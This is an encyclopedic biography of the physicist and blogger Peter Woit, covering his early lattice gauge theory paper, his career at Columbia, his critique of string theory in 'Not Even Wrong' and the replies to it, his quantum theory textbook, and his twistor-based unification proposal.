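# Peter Woit: his career, "Not Even Wrong", and his writing on AI

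## From particle physics to a mathematics department

Peter Woit (born 1957) is an American who trained as a theoretical physicist and spent most of his working life in the mathematics department of Columbia University in New York. Since 2004 he has written *Not Even Wrong*, a blog on physics and mathematics, and in 2006 he published a book of the same name. Both argue that string theory, the proposal that particles are vibrations of tiny strings, has failed to unify gravity with the other forces. Physicists credit the phrase "not even wrong" to Wolfgang Pauli, as a put-down for ideas that nobody could test. Woit also wrote a 2017 textbook on the mathematics of quantum theory, and in 2026 he began to write about how artificial intelligence is affecting mathematics and theoretical physics.

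People read Woit mainly as a critic who can follow the technical papers. In *Why String Theory Is Still Not Even Wrong* (2017), the science journalist John Horgan wrote that physics needs "watchdogs like Peter Woit" to keep it honest. Nautilus' *The Admiral of the String Theory Wars* (2015) described his blog as widely read by physicists and mathematicians, many of whom came to argue. The blog had about 1,890 posts by October 2022, according to Woit's homepage.

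### Harvard, and some physics

Woit earned bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at Harvard in 1979. As an undergraduate, he looked for someone to supervise a reading course and found Edward Witten, then a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract) and soon to be the leading figure in string theory. They met weekly for a semester, and Witten helped him learn gauge theory. Woit told this story in an interview, FirstPrinciples' *In conversation* (2025), and called Witten "a complete genius".

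Gauge theory is part of quantum field theory, which describes particles as excitations of fields that obey quantum mechanics. An electron, for example, is a ripple in a field that fills all of space. A gauge theory is a field theory whose forces follow from a symmetry that one can apply independently at each point of spacetime. Electromagnetism is the simplest example. The electron's field has a phase, which is an angle at every point. Nobody can observe the angle itself, so one can choose where to start measuring it separately at each point. Comparing the angles at neighbouring points then requires a second field that records how the choices relate, and this is the electromagnetic field. Larger symmetry groups in place of the angle give the weak and strong forces in much the same way. The Standard Model is the tested gauge theory of the known particles and every force except gravity.

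Physicists often calculate in such theories by treating a force as a small correction. For the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, this works only at high energies. Lattice gauge theory, which Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974, avoids this problem by replacing continuous spacetime with a grid of points. Each link between neighbouring points carries an element of the symmetry group, which specifies how to compare field values at the two points. The theory is then well defined, and a computer can estimate its predictions by sampling field configurations at random, a technique called Monte Carlo.

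Woit wrote his doctorate in particle theory at Princeton under Curtis Callan. A biographical note in SciLogs' *Laureates of mathematics and computer science meet the next generation* dates the degree to 1985, but Woit says he started his first postdoc in autumn 1984. He probably started it before the university conferred the degree, which is fairly common.

### A whole number on a grid

Callan suggested the project that became Woit's first paper. Some gauge fields contain a kind of twist that no smooth change can undo, and the topological charge, a whole number Q, counts these twists. Q is clearly defined in continuous spacetime, but it is not clear that it exists on a grid.

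The same problem appears in a simpler case than Woit's, with angles on a circle instead of gauge fields in four dimensions. Suppose four points on a circle have phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Going round once, by the shortest step from each phase to the next, raises the phase by 90 degrees four times, the last time from 270 back to 0. The phase therefore winds round once, which gives a winding number of 1. Gradually lowering the last phase from 270 to 170 degrees changes the steps to +90, +90, −10 and −170. These add up to zero, so the winding number drops to 0.

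No gradual change could do that on a continuous circle. On four points, it happens as the last phase passes 180 degrees, where the closing step is exactly half a turn and neither direction is shorter. Without half-turn steps, the configurations fall into separate classes, each with a fixed winding number. *Topological Charge of Lattice Abelian Gauge Theory* (2001) gives the corresponding result for gauge theories of the electromagnetic type, where removing certain exceptional configurations splits the space of fields on a periodic lattice into disconnected pieces.

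The number has physical consequences. Witten had shown in 1979, by an approximate argument, that fluctuations in Q are related to the mass of a particle called the eta-prime meson, which is much heavier than a simple symmetry argument would suggest. The quantity to compute is the topological susceptibility χ, the average of Q² divided by the volume of spacetime. Theorists had derived a prediction for it from measured particle masses:

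χ = (f²/2N) × (m²(eta) + m²(eta-prime) − 2m²(kaon)) ≈ (180 MeV)⁴

Here f is a constant known from the decay of pions, and N is the number of light kinds of quark. An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass. An earlier attempt to check the prediction on a lattice had used a formula for Q that was not a true topological invariant.

In *Topological Charge in Lattice Gauge Theory*, a four-page article in *Physical Review Letters*, Woit (1983) offered a better definition of the charge and a numerical result. He worked with the symmetry group SU(2), which is simpler than the related group SU(3) that governs the strong force. He began with the reason to think such a definition impossible. A lattice records the field only on the links, and different ways of filling in the space between them give different charges. It also seems that one could always fill in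 the field smoothly, which would make the charge zero every time.

Woit avoided this problem by restricting the filling-in. The product of the link elements around a small closed loop measures the strength of the field there, and it is close to the identity when the field is weak. On a fine enough grid, all these products are close to the identity, and Woit required them to stay close to it inside each cell too. Sometimes a smooth filling-in would break this rule, so the field must have singularities, which carry the charge. This restriction plays the same role as ruling out half-turn steps on the circle.

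Carrying out the definition cell by cell would have taken too much computing, so he used a shortcut:

1. He cut the lattice into slices of time, and in each slice his program adjusted the gauge (the free choice at each point) until the links within the slice were as near to the identity as it could get them.
2. He compared the gauges of successive slices. Each comparison assigns an element of SU(2) to every point of space, and SU(2) has the shape of a three-dimensional sphere.
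3. He counted how many times each comparison covers that sphere, and added up the counts to get Q. For this he picked one arbitrary point on the sphere and counted, with plus and minus signs, the small tetrahedra of the map that contained it.

This gave χ = (170 ± 25 MeV)⁴ on a lattice six points long in each of four directions. The result agrees well with the predicted 180 MeV, but writing it as a fourth power makes the error look smaller than it is, because χ itself more than triples between 145 and 195 MeV. The prediction also came from the masses of real particles, whose strong interactions are described by SU(3), not the SU(2) used in the calculation. Woit put the extension to SU(3) first on his list of further work. He also reported a flaw in the shortcut. At one setting, where the lattice was effectively too small to hold any charge, the program should have returned zero every time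 but did so only 90% of the time. He believed that the errors made no difference to the main result and promised a better algorithm.

Others soon got different values. *Topological charge in lattice gauge theory*, a Stony Brook dissertation with the same title as Woit's paper, found a susceptibility of (219 ± 14 MeV)⁴ for SU(2), in close agreement with two other groups. Its central value is almost three times Woit's, although the error bars on the energies nearly meet. *The Topological Charge in SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory* (1984) made a rival definition by Martin Lüscher practical by doing one of its integrals by hand. *Anomalies, gauge field topology, and the lattice* (2010) still treated it as an open question whether the susceptibility is a physical observable, because the measured charge can depend on how one smooths the field beforehand.

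The paper was an early, competent attempt at a hard problem and did not settle it. It shows that Woit came to the string theory dispute with working experience of quantum field theory, including what he calls "quite serious" computer calculations. He also traces his later research to a puzzle from those years. The geometry of gauge fields seemed clear enough to him, but not the geometry of spinors, the mathematical objects that describe matter particles such as electrons.

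### Out of physics

Woit arrived at the State University of New York at Stony Brook in autumn 1984, just as interest in string theory surged. A result by Michael Green and John Schwarz that year persuaded many theorists that the theory might unify all the forces. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, Witten recalled the early optimism that it would describe the real world. Woit did not share that optimism. The mathematicians worked in the same building, and he spent more time talking to them than to the physicists.

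After four years, Woit could see no career for himself. He told Nautilus that "nobody was going to hire you" to do mathematical physics other than string theory, and that working on something he did not believe in seemed "kind of pointless". His publications fit this account, including a 1988 paper in *Nuclear Physics* on spinors and the Standard Model.

It is harder to say how far string theory was to blame, because the job market was bad for almost everyone. *Thirty years ago in Princeton* (2013) is a physicist's memoir of the sixteen students who entered Woit's old department in 1983. Most of them wanted to be high-energy theorists, and three wrote theses on string theory. The author believes that only three or four had permanent posts fifteen years after they started. The author attributes this to the arrival of scientists from the former Soviet Union and the collapse of industrial laboratories,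 both of which came after Woit had left the field. The figures do not contradict Woit, but they suggest that a Princeton theorist of that generation had poor odds of a permanent post even without an unfashionable specialty.

He thought he might do better among mathematicians and won a postdoc at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley. According to Nautilus, he also held an unpaid position at Harvard and taught calculus at Tufts University along the way. In 1989 Columbia hired him as Ritt assistant professor, a post that did not lead to tenure.

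When that ran out after four years, the department happened to want someone for what he calls a "strange position", teaching a course and keeping the computers running. He learned Unix in a hurry and did the job for the rest of his career under various titles, the last of which was Senior Lecturer. By 2007, according to Physics World's *Blog life*, he had held a permanent but untenured post for ten years. He taught calculus, Fourier analysis, quantum mechanics and the theory of symmetry groups, and at times coordinated all the department's calculus teaching.

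He no longer holds that rank. In *Professional Update*, a blog post from mid-2025, he announced that he would go on sabbatical from 1 July and officially retire at the end of the year, partly to do research full time. He planned to keep coming in to the department most days, continue the blog, and perhaps teach a course again from spring 2027.

### Neither in nor out

Because he worked in a mathematics department, Woit could speak more freely than physicists who agreed with him felt they could. He told FirstPrinciples that many of them stay silent because they fear for their grant proposals and their students' jobs. His account rests on private conversations and is hard to check, but it is plausible. It would also explain why tenure did not embolden them, since tenure protects a professor's own salary but does not help students find jobs. Woit's salary came from teaching and maintaining computers,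 work that string theorists elsewhere had no say in.

Some of Columbia's tenured mathematicians work on string theory, so the book might have caused conflict within Woit's own department. Henry Pinkham, the chairman who hired him, joked to Nautilus that after it came out he "was expecting fights in the lounge", but none broke out. Pinkham considered Woit the "intellectual equal" of the tenured faculty and saw no sign that he resented being on call for their computers. This is some evidence against the idea that a grudge led to Woit's criticism, though Pinkham is friendly to him.

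The same job made him easy to dismiss. In 2004 an anonymous poster in the forum thread *Peter Woit's Blog* wrote that he was "just an instructor, not a professor", with only two papers on arXiv, the server where physicists post their articles before publication. His rank has no bearing on the merits of string theory, but he had indeed published little. His homepage lists four research papers from 1983 to 1989 and then none until a long sketch in 2002.

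The record had practical consequences when arXiv began to accept trackbacks, links from a paper's page to blog posts that discuss it. In February 2006, after more than three months of asking, Woit learned that the moderators were not allowing links to his posts, according to a post in his blog's *Monthly Archives* (2006). *You Don’t Need No Fancy Math or Nuthin’* (2006) relays the physicist Jacques Distler's account that arXiv accepted trackbacks only from "active researchers", and calls that criterion "slippery at best". The physicist Sean Carroll disagreed with Woit about strings but thought the exclusion was a mistake. In *Crackpots, contrarians, and the free market of ideas* (2006), he called Woit's scepticism "a legitimate opinion to hold" and argued that arXiv should err on the side of letting people in.

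Carroll had the better of this argument. Publishing new results is a poor test of whether someone has understood other people's, and a reader who follows a link can judge the post for himself. Still, the worry behind the rule is real, because a researcher who calculates in a subject every day finds out quickly when he has misunderstood it, and Woit has never worked on string theory. He grants that the subject is very hard to understand properly and says, half joking, that he uses the blog to test himself, because a string theorist tells him at once when he gets something wrong. That works only while string theorists keep reading and replying, and by 2025 he was describing discussion with them as "more and more of a waste of time".

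## The case against string theory in the blog and the book

String theory began in the late 1960s as a theory of the strong force. Physicists had found a formula that matched some features of nuclear collisions, and then saw that it would follow if the colliding particles were tiny vibrating strings. Gauge theory soon described the strong force better. The string version also had the problem that one of the string's vibrations looked like a massless particle nobody had seen. In the mid-1970s a few theorists realised that this particle behaves as the carrier of gravity should, and began to treat strings as a candidate theory of gravity and everything else.

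Each way a string can vibrate gives a particle with its own mass and spin. String theory's main attraction was its treatment of gravity. When physicists treat gravity as a small correction, as they do with electromagnetism, they get infinite answers, and removing the infinities takes an endless list of constants that only experiment could supply. Strings interact over a small region rather than at a point, as particles do, and this seems to make each term of the calculation finite.

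### Extra dimensions and supersymmetry

The equations are consistent only in ten dimensions, but people observe four, three of space and one of time. String theorists assume that the other six are curled up too small to notice, just as a garden hose looks like a line from far away even though an ant can walk around it.

The shape of the six small dimensions determines which particles and forces exist, because it limits how strings can vibrate and wrap around them. Nobody knows how to pick the right shape. Such a shape can have hundreds of holes, and fields can thread each hole in whole-number units. With 500 holes and ten choices for each, there are 10^500 combinations, a figure physicists often quote. Each stable combination is a possible universe, or "vacuum", with its own particles and constants. Physicists call the collection of these vacua the landscape.

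Most versions of string theory also include supersymmetry, a conjectured symmetry that pairs each known particle with a partner not yet observed. In the Standard Model, quantum fluctuations raise the Higgs particle's mass by a factor of about 10^17 unless unrelated numbers happen to cancel to seventeen decimal places. With supersymmetry, the fluctuations of each particle and its partner cancel automatically. The string theorist Aaron Bergman (2006), in a review of Woit's book, listed two further benefits. The lightest partner would make good dark matter. The strengths of the three forces other than gravity almost meet at very high energy in the Standard Model, and with supersymmetry they meet within the error bars.

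Nobody has seen the partners, so something must break the symmetry and make them heavy. A general description of this breaking adds 105 unknown parameters. Woit counted these against the idea, while Bergman saw them as quantities that a future collider could measure.

### Woit's argument

Woit first made his case in a short essay on arXiv, *String Theory* (2001). Physics Today rejected it, first as an article and then as a letter, and American Scientist published a revised version, *Is String Theory Even Wrong?*, in 2002. The essay already contains most of the later book's argument.

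Woit first argues that there is no theory to test. String theory gives its answers as the sum of a series, and although each term is probably finite, the sum is almost certainly infinite. A simple example of such a series is 1 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.006 + ..., where the nth term is n! divided by 10^n. The terms shrink until about the tenth and then grow without limit. The first few can still be a good approximation, but only if what they approximate has its own definition. The gauge theory of the strong force has one, on Wilson's lattice. String theorists used the name M-theory for whatever their series approximates, but could not say what it was. Woit compared claims for M-theory's beauty to a joke of Pauli's. Pauli had mocked Werner Heisenberg's unfinished unified theory by sending friends a blank rectangle, which was meant to show that he could paint like Titian, with only the technical details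 missing.

Without a definite theory, it is hard to derive a prediction, and the free choice of six-dimensional shape makes it harder. Woit argued that even an accelerator powerful enough to reveal strings directly would not help, because string theorists could offer only qualitative guesses about what it would show. He chose Pauli's phrase "not even wrong" as his title because, in his view, string theory has not yet made a claim that an experiment could contradict.

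The one exception he allowed was a simple argument in string theory that gives the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, a value at least 55 orders of magnitude above the observed one. This example does little for Woit's case because, as Bergman pointed out, the estimate is far worse without supersymmetry, so the Standard Model has the same problem.

A better objection to the charge that nobody could refute string theory is that nobody could refute quantum field theory either. It is a framework, and physicists test particular theories within it. Woit discussed this in 2005 with Clifford Johnson, a string theorist at the University of Southern California, and came to agree that the difference is one of degree. But he thought the degree was crucial, since any framework can fit the facts if one allows enough "ugly contortions". Treating the difference as one of degree improves his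 argument. The Standard Model has about 25 constants, and once experimenters have measured them, it predicts a vast number of other results. Nobody has found a string vacuum that matches the known particles in detail, let alone one that also predicts something new.

Woit traces string theory's popularity to the success of the Standard Model, which left theorists after the mid-1970s with almost no surprising data. They were used to following fashions, which did no harm when experiments kept correcting them, but without that correction string theory stayed in fashion. A young theorist with an untested idea of his own risked what Woit called "professional suicide", so some who did not believe in string theory worked on it anyway. Woit proposed that theorists stop promoting string theory to the public until it made a testable prediction, that senior researchers steer their students towards less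 popular ideas, that departments give original young researchers longer contracts, and that funding agencies stop paying for more of the same research.

According to John Horgan's review of the book in Prospect, 20 of the 22 physicists who had earned doctorates since 1981 and won tenure at six leading American universities specialised in string theory. The count must cover only particle theorists, since those departments hired far more physicists than that. It shows that the field had concentrated on one idea, but the departments may have judged that idea to be the best available.

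### The manuscript and its referees

Woit wrote most of the book in 2002, and an editor at Cambridge University Press took an interest early the next year. Woit described what followed in a 2005 blog post, *Not Even Wrong*. In the first round of review, a particle theorist outside string theory was very positive, a mathematician was non-committal, and a string theorist was extremely negative. The string theorist compared arguing against string theory to arguing against the teaching of evolution and cited one error, which Woit says the referee created by quoting a sentence out of context and changing a singular to a plural.

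The editor sent the manuscript to two more theorists who had worked on strings. One recommended publication. The other found no mistakes and agreed with many of the criticisms, but thought string theorists should be the ones to evaluate their subject. Woit agreed in principle but replied that they were not doing it. He turned down a third round of review. Two editors at other university presses liked the book but found it too controversial, and a literary agent wanted the technical chapters cut. The mathematician Roger Penrose eventually introduced Woit to his own publisher, Jonathan Cape, which published the book in Britain in June 2006. Basic Books published it in the United States that September.

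Woit took all this as evidence that string theorists would block a critical book even if they could find nothing wrong with it. The reports are anonymous and his is the only account of them, but even on that account one of the three string theorists was in favour. Bergman thought the episode reflected badly on a few referees at most. It seems better established that the university presses were cautious, since they turned down a book their editors liked.

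### The blog and its links

By the time the book came out, Woit had been making the same case on his blog for two years. He told Nautilus that he had started it because of the "huge public promotion" of a theory that was not working. His 2001 essay had already complained about a *New York Times* headline announcing that physicists had found a way to test superstrings. On the blog, he made such complaints into a series called "This Week's Hype", in which he explains what is wrong with articles and press releases that oversell string theory or related speculation. One instalment criticized a *Washington Post* opinion piece by his Columbia colleague Brian Greene, whose bestseller *The Elegant Universe* had made string theory popular.

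String theorists such as Johnson and Luboš Motl of Harvard often commented on the blog in its early years. Woit moderates heavily. In *Why did you delete my comment?* he says that he deletes most comments on some posts, usually because they are off-topic, and that he deletes comments agreeing with him far more often than comments disagreeing. Outsiders cannot check this because only he sees the deleted comments, but the long threads contain plenty of hostile replies.

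The dispute with arXiv over trackbacks lasted much longer than the argument of early 2006. Links to Woit's posts had appeared in August 2005 and then stopped. Officially, he was told only that the moderators had not recommended them. He learned of the "active researcher" rule from a former member of arXiv's advisory board, who mentioned it in the comments under Sean Carroll's *Crackpots, contrarians, and the free market of ideas*. In *Physics Catfight!* (2006), the physicist Chad Orzel suggested that a post at a university or laboratory would have been a more objective test, which Woit would have passed.

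Within a couple of years arXiv was listing links from sites such as Slashdot, which have no research record. Woit recalls in *Some History of Science* that he then set up an anonymous site praising string theory and attacking its critics, and that a moderator accepted it. He admits that doing this was obnoxious. The moderator's decision is good evidence that arXiv no longer applied its stated rule, but it doesn't show why arXiv still excluded him. Links to his posts returned in August 2017 and had stopped again by November, both times without explanation. Sophie Ritson, who studied the affair in *‘Crackpots’ and ‘active researchers’*, found that nearly all physicists agreed crackpots should be excluded, but they disagreed about how to define the term.

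### What string theorists answered

Lee Smolin, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, published *The Trouble with Physics* in the same year as Woit's book. Smolin wrote more about spacetime and Woit more about particles and mathematics, but reviewers usually discussed the two books together. Physicists in Santa Barbara held a discussion called "String Wars" in 2006, and people now use the name for the whole dispute. It was still bitter when *String and M-theory* (Duff, 2011) called Smolin's book "a venomous attack on string theory and its practitioners".

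The better replies conceded a good deal. Bergman opened his review by granting that string theory has not lived up to its initial promise, and he agreed that it is a collection of partial theories and methods of calculation. But he was impressed that the parts keep agreeing where they could have contradicted each other.

His main example was the entropy of black holes. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. Stephen Hawking's work implies that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area, in suitable units, but does not identify the arrangements. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa took a special kind of black hole that string theory can also describe as a stack of D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end. They counted the states of the stack with gravity too weak to form a black hole. Supersymmetry keeps that count the same as gravity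 gets stronger, and it matched Hawking's formula exactly, including the factor of a quarter. The two results could easily have disagreed. The match is still a check of one theory against another, for black holes unlike those astronomers observe, but no rival had done as well without extra assumptions.

Joseph Polchinski, who wrote a standard textbook on strings, reviewed both books for American Scientist under the title "All Strung Out?" and posted a version with footnotes as *Guest Blogger* (2006). He thought Woit was only partly right that the theory had no definition. Quantum field theory had gone about fifty years without a good definition, from the 1920s until lattice gauge theory. String theory gained a partial one in 1997, when Juan Maldacena conjectured that string theory in a certain curved spacetime is exactly equivalent to an ordinary quantum field theory on its boundary. The field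 theory can therefore be used to define the string theory, and several independent calculations supported the equivalence.

This is a strong answer to the claim that string theory is nothing but a divergent series. But the spacetime in question, anti-de Sitter space, is not the one we live in. Polchinski acknowledged that extending the idea to spacetimes without such a boundary would take "a major new insight".

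He blamed the lack of predictions on the size of strings, which may be as small as 10^-33 centimetres and would have to be magnified a trillion trillion times to reach the size of an atom. He also suggested that the landscape might already have had a success. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg reasoned that if there are many universes with different vacuum energies, galaxies and observers can arise only where the energy is small, but there is no reason for it to be exactly zero. Astronomers found a small positive value in 1998. The landscape would supply the many universes, but so would any other theory with enough vacua. String theorists were divided over explaining the cosmological constant this way, and Bergman reported that 80% of participants at a recent conference voted against it.

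Nobody disputed string theory's mathematical results. String theorists found that two different six-dimensional shapes can give the same physics. This is called mirror symmetry, and it turns a hard counting problem on one shape into an easier calculation on the other. In 1991 it gave the number of curves of each degree on a much-studied shape, including 317,206,375 of degree three, where mathematicians had been stuck. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) argues that producing such mathematics should count in a theory's favour when experiments are out of reach. Woit had praised the same results in 2001, but saw little connection between them and the parts of the theory meant to describe the world. His point seems right, because quantum field theory has also produced deep mathematics, some of it from field theories that describe no real particles.

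Carroll wrote *The String Theory Backlash* (2006) before he had read either book, and he objected mainly to the critics' sociological argument. He argued that physicists work on strings for intellectual reasons and would move if someone showed them a better idea, just as they had moved to strings after Green and Schwarz's result. He therefore thought critics should build an alternative instead of complaining. In the comments, a string theorist asked why anyone needed a popular book against a theory. Woit replied that a journal would reject a paper on problems the experts already knew about, and that the public had been hearing only the other side.

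Bergman objected more strongly to the book's treatment of people. Woit describes John Hagelin, a physicist who connected unified field theory with transcendental meditation, and the Bogdanov brothers, who got nonsensical papers into physics journals. He also reports that some physicists call string theory a cult, though he adds that the word does not really fit. Bergman pointed out that little of Hagelin's work, and almost none of the Bogdanovs', had anything to do with strings. He was right to complain, because these stories are irrelevant to whether the theory works and make string theorists seem foolish or dishonest. Woit had admitted to Johnson the year before that he sometimes seemed to attribute a minority's views to all string theorists.

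### Since 2006

Both sides expected the Large Hadron Collider to settle at least the question of supersymmetry. Bergman wrote that if supersymmetry explained the Higgs mass, the collider should detect it, probably by the end of the decade. The collider found the Higgs particle in 2012 but has found no supersymmetric partners, which counts heavily against the versions of supersymmetry that had seemed most attractive. String theory is not refuted, because it allows the partners to be much too heavy for any collider to produce. Woit's complaint is that the theory can't be refuted in this way. The result also removed the best hope of indirect evidence for strings.

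The question of evidence came up again in December 2024, when Woit debated the string theorist Joseph Conlon on Curt Jaimungal's podcast. Conlon, the only string theorist to volunteer, pointed to cosmological measurements and to searches for axions, hypothetical light particles that many versions of string theory contain. In *String Theory Debate*, Woit answered that an axion would be very interesting but would not in itself support string theory, though a specific pattern of interactions with other particles might. He also said he puts unification before quantum gravity because nobody can measure quantum gravity directly, so the way to test a theory of it is to unify it with the Standard Model and test the result. He came away thinking that he and most string theorists agree on "quite a bit more than people expect".

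String theorists can still fairly point out that no better alternative has won over the field, though Woit has developed a proposal of his own. In 2006 Bergman complained that the main rival, loop quantum gravity, could not even reproduce Newton's law of attraction, and neither it nor any other approach has since produced a confirmed prediction that string theory lacks. But a theory can fail before anyone finds a replacement, so the lack of one is a reason to keep looking but weak evidence for string theory.

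The argument about sociology has had a less clear outcome. Carroll predicted that string theory would either make contact with reality or lose people to other subjects, and many have moved away from it. Woit told FirstPrinciples in 2025 that even some of its most vocal supporters no longer work on it, and that Witten rarely publishes on it. So theorists were freer to leave than Woit's account implied. Carroll's account suggests they would leave because a better theory appeared, but that is not why they left. Woit also complains that some still promote string theory though they no longer work on it.

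Public opinion of string theory has shifted more than physicists' opinion. Woit said in the same interview that people used to say "a lot of dumb things about how great string theory was" and now say stupid things about how terrible it is. He doubted that this was much of an achievement. He had hoped that his book and Smolin's would start a serious discussion, but instead he saw very smart people on both sides behave "in a very tribal way". He did not think anything would change the minds of those promoting string theory, and added, "maybe I'm the same."

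## The 2017 textbook and his own route to unification

Woit thinks that theorists without new data should look to mathematics for guidance, particularly representation theory, the study of how symmetries act on vector spaces. He sees quantum mechanics as fundamentally representation theory, and he expects progress to come from taking this mathematics further, without strings or extra dimensions.

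A symmetry group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. A representation assigns each operation a linear transformation of a vector space, so that carrying out two operations in succession corresponds to applying their transformations in succession. Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system by a vector with complex coordinates, so the states of a system with a symmetry form a representation. Measurable quantities also come from this representation. The energy operator describes how a state changes under a small shift in time, and the momentum operator describes how it changes under a small shift in space.

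The mathematician Hermann Weyl saw this in the earliest days of quantum mechanics and wrote a book about it. Some physicists complained of a "Gruppenpest", a plague of groups. Most physicists now use groups as a tool, but Woit gives them a larger role. In a comment on his blog post *Symmetry and Physics*, he wrote that the basic postulate of classical mechanics is a specific Lie algebra (the rules that very small symmetry operations obey), and that the postulate of quantum mechanics is a specific representation of it. The central rule is QP − PQ = iħ, where Q is position, P is momentum and ħ is Planck's constant. A theorem of Marshall Stone and John von Neumann shows that this rule has essentially one representation, so accepting the rule also determines the representation.

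The theorem holds only for a finite number of particles. A quantum field has infinitely many degrees of freedom, which allow many inequivalent representations, so the idea is neatest in the part of physics that people already understood.

### A circle and a spinor

Rotations of a circle are the simplest case. If a rotation by the angle θ multiplies a complex number by a factor f(θ), then two rotations in a row multiply it by both factors, so f(θ₁ + θ₂) = f(θ₁)f(θ₂). The smooth solutions that preserve length are f(θ) = e^(iqθ), where q is a real number. But a turn of 360 degrees, or 2π radians, brings the circle back to where it started, so e^(2πiq) must equal 1, which requires q to be an integer.

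Electric charge corresponds to a symmetry of this kind, the freedom to choose the electron field's phase. Shifting the phase by θ multiplies a field of charge q by e^(iqθ). If the phase shifts form a circle, a full turn must leave the field unchanged, so charge comes in whole units. Quarks have charges one third or two thirds the size of the electron's, so the unit has to be a third of the electron's charge. If the shifts formed an endless line instead, no shift would lead back to the start and q could be any number. Electromagnetism by itself does not rule this out, so the question of why charge comes in whole units becomes the question of why the group is a circle.

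An electron has spin one half, so its spin has two basic states, up and down along a chosen axis. Rotating the electron about that axis by θ multiplies the up state by e^(−iθ/2) and the down state by e^(iθ/2). At 360 degrees both factors are −1, which the argument about the circle seems to forbid. Quantum mechanics allows it because multiplying a whole state by −1 changes no measurement. A true representation requires replacing the rotation group with SU(2), which has two elements for each rotation, differing by a sign. The electron's two-component vector is a spinor, which returns to its original value after two full turns.

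The sign does matter when only part of a system turns. In 1975 experimenters split a beam of neutrons in two, turned the spins in one half with a magnetic field, and recombined the halves. They had to turn the spins by about 720 degrees to get the original interference pattern back.

### The textbook

Springer published Woit's 668-page *Quantum Theory, Groups and Representations* in November 2017. It began as notes for a year-long Columbia course that he taught in 2012–13 and again two years later. He wrote the book for mathematics students who want to learn some quantum mechanics and for physics students who have already seen some and want to know the mathematics behind it. The course required only linear algebra and multivariable calculus, though he admits a reader would benefit from "quite a bit more".

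Woit begins with the circle group and SU(2), whereas many quantum mechanics courses begin with the Schrödinger equation for a single particle and go on to approximation methods and scattering. He reaches the free particle only in the tenth chapter. The hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator follow, then spinors, systems of many particles, and non-relativistic quantum fields. Relativity comes in around chapter 40, and the course ends with an introduction to the Standard Model. The treatment is not fully rigorous, but he tries to mark where rigour would be hard to achieve.

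He left out much of what standard textbooks cover and advises reading his book alongside one. Its main subject is free fields, which do not interact, and the section on connecting quantum theories to experimental results is in the final chapter, "Further Topics". A student could finish the book understanding why an electron has spin but with little idea how to calculate what happens when two electrons collide.

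Woit kept the copyright to the textbook, and he offers a free version with essentially the same content on his website. He has kept revising it, and a version from October 2024 is still marked "under construction" on its title page. His homepage links to a published review, *Woit's Way*. The mathematician Michel Talagrand, who later won the Abel Prize, read many drafts and gave what Woit calls "extensive detailed criticism".

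The chapter on the Standard Model ends with questions the model leaves open: why it has these gauge groups, why the particles fall into these representations, why there are three generations (copies of each kind of matter particle with different masses), where the Higgs field comes from, and how gravity fits in. In his research, Woit tries to answer some of these questions with the same mathematics.

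### Back to an old idea

In June 2002 Woit posted *Quantum Field Theory and Representation Theory: A Sketch*, suggesting that one might understand the Standard Model through the representations of its gauge symmetries. A gauge symmetry allows a separate transformation at every point, so the symmetry groups are infinite-dimensional, and mathematicians know little about their representations in four dimensions. *Towards a Grand Unified Theory of Mathematics and Physics*, which he wrote for an essay contest in 2015, is broader, but like the earlier paper it is closer to a research programme than to a theory. He argued that mathematics and physics share a deep unity and pointed to unexplained analogies between number theory and quantum field theory.

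Woit now describes his 1988 paper on spinors and the Standard Model as a very early version of the more definite proposal. He told FirstPrinciples that he had once convinced himself the idea would not work, but returned to it during the COVID lockdowns.

It starts from a standard trick called Wick rotation. In relativity, the squared distance between two events is x² + y² + z² − t², in units where light has speed 1. Setting t = −iτ changes the minus sign to a plus and turns spacetime into an ordinary four-dimensional space, called Euclidean, in which no direction is special. Physicists use Wick rotation because many calculations make sense only in the Euclidean version. A state of energy E carries a factor e^(−iEt), which oscillates for ever, but in terms of τ the factor is e^(−Eτ), which decays. Lattice calculations, including the one in Woit's first paper, usually use Euclidean space.

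### How one of the rotation groups becomes a force

Rotations in four dimensions have a peculiar property. One can write the point (τ, x, y, z) as a two-by-two matrix

X = τ1 − i(xσ₁ + yσ₂ + zσ₃)

where 1 is the identity matrix and the σs are the Pauli matrices, three standard matrices that describe spin. The determinant of X is τ² + x² + y² + z², the squared distance from the origin. Elements of SU(2) are two-by-two matrices with determinant 1. If L and R are two of them, then replacing X with LXR⁻¹ leaves the distance unchanged, and every four-dimensional rotation has this form. One can choose L and R independently, so the rotations split into two separate copies of SU(2). In *Euclidean Twistor Unification* (2021), Woit stresses that this happens only in four dimensions.

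One copy acts on left-handed spinors and the other on right-handed spinors. But in ordinary spacetime, what a rotation does to a right-handed spinor determines what it does to a left-handed one.

To get back from Euclidean space to a physical theory, one has to choose which direction is imaginary time. Let T be the matrix for that direction. Under a rotation T becomes LTR⁻¹, just as X does, so the combination T⁻¹X becomes

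(RT⁻¹L⁻¹)(LXR⁻¹) = R(T⁻¹X)R⁻¹

L has cancelled, so for positions measured relative to the time direction in this way, the left-handed SU(2) does nothing and the right-handed one carries out all the ordinary rotations of space. Woit proposes that the left-handed SU(2) is therefore an internal symmetry, one that acts on particles without moving anything in space, and that it is the SU(2) of the weak force. T still changes under L, and he identifies T with the Higgs field. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field's non-zero value in empty space breaks the weak symmetry, and the choice of a time direction would do the same.

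The cancellation alone proves little, since one can make many symmetries vanish by measuring everything relative to an object that shares them. Woit's better reason to doubt the usual picture is that Wick rotation causes problems for chiral particles. In ordinary spacetime, one can build a vector from a right-handed spinor and its complex conjugate, but in Euclidean space one needs both right-handed and left-handed spinors. A theory with a single Weyl spinor, which has only one handedness, therefore has no straightforward Euclidean version. The usual remedy is to add spinors of the other handedness and then double the number again. The problem affects the Standard Model because the weak force treats left and right differently.

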